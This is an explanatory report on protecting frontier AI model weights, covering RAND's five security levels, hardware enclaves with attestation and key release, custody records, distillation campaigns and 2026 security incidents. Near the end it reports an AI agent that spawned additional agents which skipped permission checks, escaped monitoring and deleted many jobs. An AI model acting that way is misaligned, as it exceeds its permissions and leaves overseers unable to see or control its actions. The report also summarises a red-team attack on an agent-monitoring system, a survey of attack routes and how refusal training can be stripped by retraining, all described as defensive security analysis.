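# Securing Frontier Model Weights: Enclaves, Custody Records and Signatures as Minimum Standards

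## What model weights are and what can protect them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights in a long fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The program for this is short, and much of it is public knowledge. Nearly everything that separates a strong model from a useless one is in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers and governments therefore want to prevent the theft of weights from frontier models, which are the models at or near the highest capability of their time.

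Weights are stored on disk as ordinary files, whose total size is the number of weights times the bytes used for each. The leading closed developers do not publish how many weights their models have, but Meta reported 405 billion for the largest version of Llama 3.1. At two bytes each, those take up 810 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights at the same precision would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Rounding each weight to one byte halves the size, usually with a small loss of quality.

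Stealing a leading model is much cheaper than developing one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review written for governments, put the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A competitor who steals one can reuse, retrain or sell it at negligible further cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips. The thief still needs machines to run the model, so "negligible" is a little strong, but a single server with eight high-end chips can hold the 810 gigabytes of the Llama example.

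A stolen model cannot be recalled, and it also comes without most of its safeguards. Filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse and the power to close an account all depend on the model running on the developer's own servers, so they don't protect a stolen copy. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests. That training is stored in the weights, but anyone who holds them can weaken the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. Researchers know this from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is a more lasting defence. It can work ten times better against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful abilities.

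### From training to serving

During training, thousands of chips adjust the weights over weeks or months, and the system periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint. The final checkpoint goes into storage, along with backups and the variants that staff make for testing. It then travels over networks to data centres, often run by a cloud company, where chips load it into memory and use it to answer users' requests. Engineers call this last stage serving, or inference.

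Serving exposes the weights most widely. *CloakLM* describes inference as running on rented chips, in shared data centres and in many countries, with the same checkpoint staying in place through millions of requests. An intruder at this stage gets the finished model instead of the incomplete one available during training, and has many machines to search for a weakness and plenty of time to do it.

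The stages also differ in how well encryption protects them. Encrypting files stored on a disk or sent between data centres is routine. But ordinary chips can multiply only unencrypted numbers, so a server has to decrypt the weights into its memory to run the model. Someone who controls the server's operating system or has physical access to the machine may be able to read them there. Mathematical methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for models of this size.

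### The vocabulary of protection

Suppose a developer sends a weight file to a cloud company. The developer scrambles the file with an *encryption key*, a secret number that also unscrambles it, so a network technician who copies the file in transit cannot read it without the key. To check that the file arrived unchanged, the cloud company computes its *hash*, a short number calculated from the whole file that differs if even one bit changes, and compares it with the hash the developer announced. An attacker who can swap the file might swap the announced hash too. A *digital signature* guards against this by proving cryptographically that the holder of a key vouched for the file and that the file has not changed since. The developer signs with a private key, and the cloud company checks the signature with the matching public key.

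*Attestation* is a signed statement from hardware about which code and configuration it is running, so it lets the developer check the machine rather than the file. For example, the cloud company's chip reports that it has loaded only the approved serving program. In *key release*, the developer hands over the decryption key only after checking such a report.

A model's *provenance* is the record of where it came from and what was done to produce it, for example that a file is a particular base model after a particular round of safety training. *Chain of custody* is the unbroken record of who held or used the weights, when, and under whose authority. It might show that an engineer copied the file to a test cluster on 3 March with her manager's approval.

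The last two terms concern copies that have already leaked. A *watermark* here is a hidden mark in the model itself. The developer shifts certain weights in a slightly different secret pattern for each customer, so that a leaked copy points to the customer who had it. (The better-known watermarks on AI-generated text and pictures mark a model's outputs and do not identify stolen files.) A *fingerprint* is any natural or deliberate feature by which people can recognise a model or others derived from it, such as answering a nonsense question in a way that no unrelated model does.

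Security writers use "enclave" in two senses. One is an isolated zone, a tightly restricted part of a network with few ways in and few people allowed access. The other is a hardware enclave, a processor feature that keeps code and data encrypted or isolated during processing, even from the machine's operator. A developer can have either without the other. An administrator inside an isolated zone can still read the weights if the zone uses ordinary servers, and a hardware enclave can run on a rented machine in an ordinary cloud. A rule that says "keep the weights in an enclave" could therefore require either locked doors and firewalls or particular chips, and a company could satisfy one reading while ignoring the other.

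### Preventing, detecting, tracing

These measures do different jobs, and a good deal of confusion comes from expecting one to do another's.

| Measure | Main job | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting files at rest and in transit | Prevents theft | The server must decrypt the weights to use them |
| Isolated zone | Prevents theft | People and software already inside |
| Hardware enclave with attestation and key release | Prevents theft | Flaws in the chip or in the approved code |
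| Limit on outbound data | Prevents or delays theft | A patient thief, or one who carries out a drive |
| Hash and digital signature | Detect tampering | A stolen copy passes the same check |
| Custody record | Helps trace a copy | Copying that bypasses the log |
| Weight watermark or fingerprint | Helps trace a copy | A thief who never shows the copy to anyone |

A signature protects a model's user against a doctored file, such as one into which an attacker has trained a hidden behaviour. It does not stop copying, and a thief can even use it to confirm that the stolen file is genuine. Custody records and watermarks also help mainly after a theft, though they may deter an employee who expects investigators to identify him. Bengio and colleagues call it an open problem to make marks in weights, and identifying behaviours, survive later changes to the model, which a thief would try to make.

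Specialists seem to prioritize prevention. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) collected the views of more than 20 people from industry, government and research. A national strategy to deter other states from theft and sabotage ranked first in importance among the priorities for AI security. Protecting weights and other components with hardware enclaves ranked fourth, and a purpose-built, tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Signatures, custody records and watermarks do not appear by name in the top ten.

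### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Thefts could have gone unreported, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. The finding also excludes leaks by people with legitimate access, such as the Miqu leak of 2024, in which a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. The reviewers did not treat the lack of known thefts as proof of good defences. They cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, those at the top of the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, and they note that some developers have made no public security commitments.

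Several incidents in 2026 exposed systems or data close to the model weights, but there is no public confirmation that anyone took the weights themselves. In March a packaging error exposed some 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, a programming tool Anthropic built around its model, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that in April a handful of users in a private chat group got into the unreleased model by guessing where it was located online. "Leaked" is misleading here, because the users could send the model requests but did not have a copy of it. This was a serious failure of access control, but Anthropic could cut off their access, which it could not have done with a copied file. Attackers also stole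 prompts, the text that users send to models, from three hosting companies, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

The breaches at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI systems for more than 10,000 customers, are harder to classify. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two. In the first, a known criminal group took billing information and secrets, the credentials that let people and programs into other systems. In the second, intruders came through an outside cloud provider, reached Fireworks' development machines, ran their own program there, and accessed datasets and "other AI-related data", which may or may not include weights. These incidents therefore do not overturn the finding of December 2025, but they are still a concern because a weight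 thief could use the same route through a supplier to developers' machines.

Insiders are also a threat. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer, alleging that he stole AI trade secrets and shared them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

### Distillation

The "model theft" in the title of the OECD entry refers to distillation, not theft of weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a "teacher" model, which costs less than training from scratch. Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of using networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities in this way, through its answers. Companies also routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.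 Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the campaigns that came to light in February 2026 as adversarial because they relied on fraudulent accounts and on deliberately evading the developers' defences.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published the fullest official account on 8 September 2026 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of drawing billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The requests went through the developers' ordinary interfaces, through cloud providers and resellers, and through a grey market of "transfer stations" that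 hide where a customer is. One target was the models' step-by-step reasoning. A model trained on this reasoning learns method as well as facts, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The accusation is unusually specific, but some of its dates don't fit. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1 first appeared. Perhaps the agencies mean later versions of the DeepSeek models, or the dates are imprecise. They claim only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, and SecureWorld points out that they offer no direct evidence of state direction.

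A distiller trains new weights to imitate a model, without taking the model's weight file. How good the imitation is remains in dispute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that companies that build on distillation should have little confidence in the integrity and reliability of the result, Axios reported. But the agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say it shortens their timelines significantly, which suggests that the imitations are useful.

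Hardware enclaves, outbound limits sized to catch a weight file, and signatures therefore do little to stop distillation, because the material leaves as answers to what look like paying customers. The agencies instead recommend watching for abnormal accounts and usage, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between companies. A developer that alters answers might mistake honest heavy users for distillers and quietly give them worse ones. Researchers are working on tests of whether one model is a retrained or distilled version of another, which could help expose weight theft or distillation.

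### What a US minimum standard could be

The three agencies' recommendations are *voluntary guidance*, the most common form of security standard in the United States. CISA, for example, "encourages" organisations to review and apply its *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). A company that ignores such guidance breaks no law, though a court or an insurer might later treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

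A *pledge* is a company's public promise to take certain measures, often made alongside its competitors and at the government's invitation. The company can usually withdraw, and the main penalty is embarrassment, although consumer-protection authorities may act against a company that deceives customers about its security.

A *contract condition* binds only developers that sell to the government. If a federal agency buys access to a model on condition that the developer keeps the weights in hardware enclaves, the developer can lose the contract for failing to do so and face a fraud suit for falsely certifying that it has. An *export licence condition* applies to companies that need the Commerce Department's permission to send controlled chips or technology abroad. The department can require security measures as a condition of the licence, but that requirement does not cover a data centre in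 Texas for which nobody needs a licence.

Only a statute, or a regulation issued under one, can bind private frontier developers generally, whether or not they sell to the government or export anything. Its effect depends largely on which models it covers, whether it requires a specific measure or only "reasonable" security, who inspects, and what the penalties are. A law or contract can also make a voluntary standard binding by incorporating it by reference. NIST SP 800-53, the federal government's catalogue of security controls, is voluntary for most private companies but mandatory for federal agencies because the law requires them to follow it.

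## RAND's five security levels and where the leading laboratories stand

Discussions of weight security in the United States mostly use a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024). AI companies had begun to promise stronger security for more capable models, but outsiders had no common way to judge what a given set of measures would achieve. The report therefore ties each level to a kind of attacker. A developer at SL3 should probably be able to stop a criminal gang. One at SL5 should have a fair chance against the most capable states, even when they make the theft a top priority.

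### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people for its report. Six were government specialists in information security, six were security experts from industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The other 18 worked or had worked for frontier AI companies. They knew the systems best, but some of their employers would have to pay for the measures the report recommended.

Using these interviews and the published literature, RAND sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways to steal weights, and estimated how feasible each way was for each class. It then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it protects against. RAND adjusted these initial assignments over several rounds of expert comment, because defences interact and a good system needs spare layers in case one fails.

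RAND's list has 38 "attack vectors". RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Readers can't check the secret cases, but only a small number of entries depend on them.

| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker does not know about |
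| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor hidden in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding another, less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending the model a prompt that makes the server run code |
| Reaching well-separated data or networks | 3 | Reading secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
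| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment that the developer buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Getting a spy hired |

Only the first four categories, which contain 15 of the 38 attack vectors, are ordinary digital security. A developer that spends its whole security budget on them leaves the other 23 vectors open. RAND also lists distillation, under AI-specific attacks, because it counted mimicking a model as part of the problem.

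### Five classes of attacker

RAND labels the attackers OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity", and describes each class by the largest operation it could mount.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
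| OC4 | Capable states, in a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The unknown software flaw in the first table is called a zero-day. *Securing AI Model Weights* mentions $500,000 as the kind of price quoted for one in the Chrome browser. That is 500 times an amateur's budget and 50 times a lone professional's. It is half of a crime syndicate's budget, a twentieth of a standard state operation's and a tiny fraction of a top-priority operation's. The gap is probably wider in practice, because states that already have the staff and tools to find such flaws can use each one many times, so an extra operation costs them much less than the market price.

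The report scores the feasibility of each attack vector for each class of attacker from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score estimates the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack on an average technology company with only basic security. The attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. A score of 5 therefore does not mean that a state can steal the weights of OpenAI or Anthropic, which are better defended than the company assumed in the scoring.

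Eight of the 38 attack vectors score 1 for the three lower classes of attacker but higher for at least one of the two state classes, so under RAND's rule, defences against them start only at SL4 or SL5. These upper levels also rest on the weakest estimates. The experts largely agreed about hacking and about the less capable attackers, but differed widely over spies, break-ins, suppliers and what the best-resourced states can do. The RAND researchers suspect they have underestimated the threat. Many of the national security experts they spoke to said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

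### What each level adds

SL1 and SL2 consist largely of what any careful software company does, such as installing updates promptly, requiring more than a password to log in, and encrypting stored files.

At SL3 the developer begins to treat the weights differently from its other data. It keeps all copies on a small number of monitored systems and gives few people access to them. Staff work with a model through an interface that makes copying the weights file difficult. This is practical because, as RAND points out, most uses of the weights do not require freely reading the whole file. Measures against insiders also become essential, since the attackers at this level include disgruntled employees who already have access. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that countering them deserved significant effort.

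SL4 must withstand an intelligence agency that can bribe an engineer, intercept communications and tamper with equipment before delivery. Hardware enclaves belong mainly at this level and above, because they protect weights in use from someone who already controls the server. RAND still urged developers to start adopting them immediately, along with the cheaper access limits.

SL5 calls for completely isolated networks for training and research, and for physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It also calls for purpose-built hardware that stores the weights and releases only the model's answers, like the sealed devices banks use to sign transactions without revealing the key. Some of this did not exist in 2024, and RAND expected that reaching SL5 would take years and require help from national security agencies.

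RAND defined each level by the kind of attacker a company can withstand, so a company's level can fall as attackers improve, even if its defences stay the same. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US government agencies with Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If tools like this let ten criminals do what used to take a hundred state employees, defences that met SL3 in 2024 may not meet it now. A legal standard that names a level would have to specify who updates the measures required to meet it.

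### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) called some leading laboratories' defences against espionage "pitiful" in a report on work by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies and had spoken to insiders. A later essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put frontier companies broadly at SL3.

The newest estimate is slightly lower. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report. The reviews are not public, so outsiders cannot see which measures the two companies lack.

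Two former White House officials criticised the companies by name. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what a defence against China would need. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had earlier led intelligence operations at the NSA, as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her experience gives her view weight, but it is not a fully independent check on RAND's scale, because RAND consulted her as an expert for the 2024 report.

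Rosen also said that better security would require the companies to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow the development of new models. She wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that the companies had already been recruiting people with intelligence backgrounds. These recruits know how states operate, but the companies still depend on the government for current intelligence about a particular state's plans.

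Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, because an outside reviewer can miss defences that a company keeps secret, and the true level might be higher. But an outside reviewer can also miss weaknesses. Earlier in the year a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. That system is separate from the protection of weights, but the episode shows that inside access can also lower an estimate.

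### What Anthropic's own report concedes

Anthropic's public statements also come close to the rating it disputes. In August 2026 it published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its models, with an appendix on weight security that a security blogger summarises in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. It says no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of defending against those two threats.

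Anthropic does not claim to stop states, and nobody disputes that this places it below SL4. It also does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, which bears on SL3. RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates and scored each attack by the class member best at it. Anthropic therefore seems to fall short of SL3 by its own account, unless "sophisticated" means only insiders who work for a state. In its reply, Anthropic challenges how RAND reached its conclusion more than the conclusion itself.

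The appendix lists ten controls, and several fit RAND's third level well. Two people must approve access to weights, staff log in with physical security keys on authorised devices, only approved programs can run, and administrators of the cloud systems must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic also divides its network into segments, watches for unusual activity and limits outbound data. Hardware enclaves are not among the ten. Anthropic withheld caveats on six controls from the public version and did not say which six, so a reader can't tell how completely any one of the ten works.

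Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. Every new data centre adds places to attack, and the cloud companies that run them differ in how mature their security is. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders are catching up. Developers are also checking customers' identities and resisting distillation, which blocks other ways to get a model's abilities without its safeguards and makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. If Anthropic is right, blocking distillation increases the need to protect weights.

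The same report describes two incidents involving routes that an ordinary perimeter does not cover. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, and had access for about two weeks. This may be the Mythos incident described earlier. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody reached the weights, but the contractors got in through a supplier, one of RAND's nine categories.

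In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start additional agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover any of these additional agents, and staff noticed only because of the deletion. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

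The insiders in RAND's 2024 report were people. An AI agent that works with an employee's permissions has similar access, and it can act faster and in many copies at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models. A standard that counts and vets only human staff would miss such agents.

### Whether SL5 is attainable

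Some security specialists doubt that anyone can keep a file in regular use from a top state attacker, and past breaches considerably support that view. RAND lists successful breaches of US intelligence agencies, American nuclear power plants, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. Secrecy was central to the work of several of these victims. AsiaOne reported that the networks in the suspected Artex attacks included sensitive ones that the CIA and FBI use, although that does not mean the hackers reached classified files.

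AI companies also have to defend against well-funded attackers who break into heavily guarded places for a living. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea may spend $400 million to $800 million. A former FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

RAND defines an SL5 system as one that could plausibly be said to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states, so SL5 does not promise certainty. Such operations are rare even for those states, because each ties up people and tools that they could use elsewhere. A defence that only such an operation could defeat therefore protects the weights from all other attackers.

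A system that stops most top-priority operations can still fail often. If a single operation has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding against an SL5 system, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because both sides learn from a failure, but the calculation shows why the number of determined attackers matters. The number of targets matters too. If three companies have models of similar strength, a thief needs to breach only the worst-defended one, so SL5 at one company is worth much less while its rivals stay at SL3. This is perhaps the best argument for a common minimum, because no company can fix the problem by spending money on its own security alone.

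Weights are much larger than most of the secrets that states steal, which helps the defender. A spy can photograph a document or memorise a password, but a frontier model takes up terabytes, and moving that much data is slow and conspicuous if the developer is watching. The developer may also need to protect the weights for only a limited time, because a model loses much of its commercial value once better ones appear, though any dangerous abilities it has remain dangerous.

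The harder problem is that customers expect to use the model at any hour, from anywhere. A developer can, with some inconvenience, disconnect its training network from the outside world, but not the servers that answer the public. Whether SL5 is possible for a commercial model therefore depends largely on hardware that lets questions in and answers out while making it impossible, or very slow, to extract the weights. No developer is yet known to have built such a system and had it withstand an attack by a capable state. The critics are right that SL5 remains unproven, but that gives a developer no reason to stay at SL3, where even a standard state operation would probably succeed.

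None of the levels deals fully with a developer's own government. *Securing AI Model Weights* assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

### Secrets other than weights

A different objection is that the weights may not be the most valuable thing to steal, since stolen methods could improve every model a thief trains afterwards rather than provide just one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applied RAND's method to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. According to the paper, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company two years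 behind in its methods would need roughly eight times as much computing power for the same result.

These insights are also much harder to guard. They are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and a few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. Of the 44 attack vectors the report lists, participants rated those involving human intelligence as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, even amateurs. Employees also reveal information at conferences and parties without meaning to. Outbound data limits sized for terabytes would not block a one-sentence message, and a hardware enclave cannot protect what an engineer remembers.

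Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five "insight security levels" to match the five for weights. All of them divide up the knowledge so that few people and few machines hold the whole of it. The lower levels resemble good corporate practice. The top two could require shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect insight security to disrupt daily work more than weight security does, because a company can lock up a file without restricting everyone who knows how its models work. Researchers with other job offers might leave.

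The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 are also small, valuable secrets. US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that can break certain encryption standards, Mehta reported. A method like that could fit in a short document, and an adversary who stole it could use it without running a frontier model.

Weights are still worth protecting despite this objection, because someone who steals a method still has to pay to train a model, an expense that stealing the weights avoids. The two kinds of protection also depend on each other. Weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so the 2026 report builds its measures for insights on suitable weight security. A company could still sensibly choose different levels for the two, and the report gives the example of SL4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

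## Running a model inside a hardware enclave

A hardware enclave protects weights during serving, when ordinary file encryption no longer can. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, blocks all other software, including the operating system, from reading it, and disables the debugging tools engineers normally use to inspect a running program. The industry calls this *confidential computing*.

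Intel's SGX enclaves protect a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Cloud companies use software called a hypervisor to divide a physical server into these simulated computers, and the hypervisor can normally read every one it runs. Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX after its Diamond Rapids processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

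Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to serve a large model inside a hardware enclave. Pattern Labs is a security company, now called Irregular, whose staff also helped write *AI Security Priorities*. The design protects the weights only during inference, so an attacker could still steal them from an insecure backup elsewhere.

### Following one key

Suppose a developer rents servers to run an 810-gigabyte model, the size of the largest Llama 3.1. The developer first generates a *weight key*, typically 32 random bytes, and encrypts the file with it. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can safely handle at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so the developer must split the file into at least 12 pieces. The developer then encrypts the weight key with a second key, the master key, which never leaves a *key service*, a separate system that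 holds keys and uses them only under set rules. The developer can now store the encrypted file and the encrypted weight key in ordinary cloud storage.

When a rented server starts, a security chip records a hash of each piece of software before it runs, and combines the hashes so that a change to any piece changes the final value. This *measured start-up* lets anyone who checks the final value detect altered software, but it does not prevent that software from running.

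The enclave first runs a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so the developer can let the cloud company and even customers inspect its code. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches the company's own design, which keeps most of the serving software outside the enclave, where engineers can change it often. Only a small loader handles unencrypted data. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server, which checks that several engineers have reviewed the code.

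The enclave creates a new public-private key pair. The hardware then signs an attestation report containing the start-up measurements and the public key. Ordinary software on the host carries the report to the key service, because the enclave has no network connection of its own.

The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved programs. If both checks succeed, it decrypts the weight key, re-encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host carries this message too but cannot read it, because the private key exists only inside the enclave. The enclave recovers the weight key, fetches the encrypted file and decrypts the weights.

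The weights still have to reach the GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. If the GPU has enclave features, it can get the weight key directly from the key service, so the main processor (CPU) handles only encrypted data. Alternatively, the CPU enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the GPU. Nvidia's H100 uses the second method. If the GPU has no enclave features, a developer can reserve it for the CPU enclave and send it the weights unencrypted, an approach that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight".

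The weights end up unencrypted in the GPU's memory. The GPU blocks unauthorised reads but does not encrypt the memory's contents, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow, as *CloakLM* explains.

| Step | What the developer has to trust | What happens if the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the file | The machine that encrypts it, and the deletion of unencrypted copies | A thief takes an unencrypted copy |
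| Measured start-up | The security chip and the first start-up code | Altered software passes as approved software |
| Attestation report | The secrecy of the hardware's signing key | An attacker forges a report |
| Check by the key service | The list of approved programs and everyone who can edit it | An attacker's program qualifies for the key |
| Key release | The randomness and secrecy of the enclave's fresh key pair | The host reads the weight key in transit |
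| Decryption | The loader and every software library in it | The loader leaks the weights |
| Transfer to the GPU | The GPU's hardware, internal software and driver | An attacker reads the weights on the way or in GPU memory |

### People who can change the rules

The easiest way around an enclave may be to edit the key service's list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud. While the enclave continues to work correctly, the attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, gives himself permission to decrypt them, and uses the key service as any authorised user would.

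The security of the weights therefore depends heavily on where the key service runs. The cloud company's service is the most convenient, but a rogue insider there might get at the weights. A service on the developer's own machines removes that risk, but the developer has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network. The third option is to generate the weight key inside the enclave and never let it out, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. This option is the most awkward because some enclaves have no permanent storage and would have to stay switched on to keep the key.

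Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load weights. This seems practical, since a server loads the weights once and then keeps them in GPU memory. Each key release leaves a log entry, and a signed custody record could specify the conditions for release.

A program's approval also needs to end when the program is replaced. If engineers find a flaw in the loader and install a new version, the old version still produces a genuine report. An attacker can run the old version, obtain the key and then exploit the flaw, unless someone has removed that version from the list of approved programs.

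New versions of the enclave's code are also a risk, because anyone who can get code approved can make the enclave release the weights. Reviewing the source code helps only if the compiled program matches it. The recommended design therefore uses reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source separately and compare the results bit by bit. The build tools need protection too. At a 2016 security conference, two researchers showed that the setup for building SGX enclaves downloaded tools over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced them.

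### Which attackers an enclave stops

A thief who steals disks from the data centre gets only encrypted files, though these could become useful later if the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. Malware on the host can shut the enclave down or interfere with its messages, but it should not be able to read the weights. The same should be true of a cloud company's administrators.

Anthropic's sketch offers less protection against the cloud provider. Features for sharing encrypted memory with a GPU were not yet well established, so Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure the building and the hypervisor in the meantime. Under this interim plan, the provider's ordinary administrators lose access, but a provider that deliberately altered the hypervisor could still be a threat.

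An enclave also doesn't prevent attackers from exploiting flaws in the code it protects. The loader has to accept users' requests, and a malicious request that triggers a bug could make the loader send out the weights through a permitted channel. Anthropic is considering an additional limit on outbound data from the servers that hold unencrypted weights, which would slow such a leak.

The developer's own staff may also be a risk. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer might give up direct access to the weights from the start of training. It would have to train the model inside enclaves, or harden the training machines and destroy the unencrypted copies as soon as the model is ready. Researchers who study a model's weights or keep retraining it would find this very restrictive.

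### Speed and adoption

*CloakLM* puts the added delay from enclaves at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, citing two measurement papers, and gives this delay as one reason most models still run without enclaves. One of the two, *Confidential LLM Inference* by Chrapek and colleagues (2025), found a smaller slowdown on GPUs. An H100 in confidential mode processed 4 to 8 per cent less text in a given time, and the loss shrank as requests became longer and more numerous. The same paper found that CPU enclaves increased delays by up to 20 per cent. The GPU result makes sense because much of the extra work is encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and a busy GPU spends most of its time calculating with weights it already holds.

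A developer that loses 8 per cent of its capacity needs about nine more servers per hundred to make up for it. That is expensive at the scale of a frontier company, but hardly prohibitive for its most dangerous models.

Size is a harder limit, because protection extends only as far as the chipmaker's own connections between chips. *CloakLM* names Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, as the largest protected unit. A model spread over several racks sends data across a network that the enclave hardware does not encrypt, and a single machine without enclave features breaks the protection.

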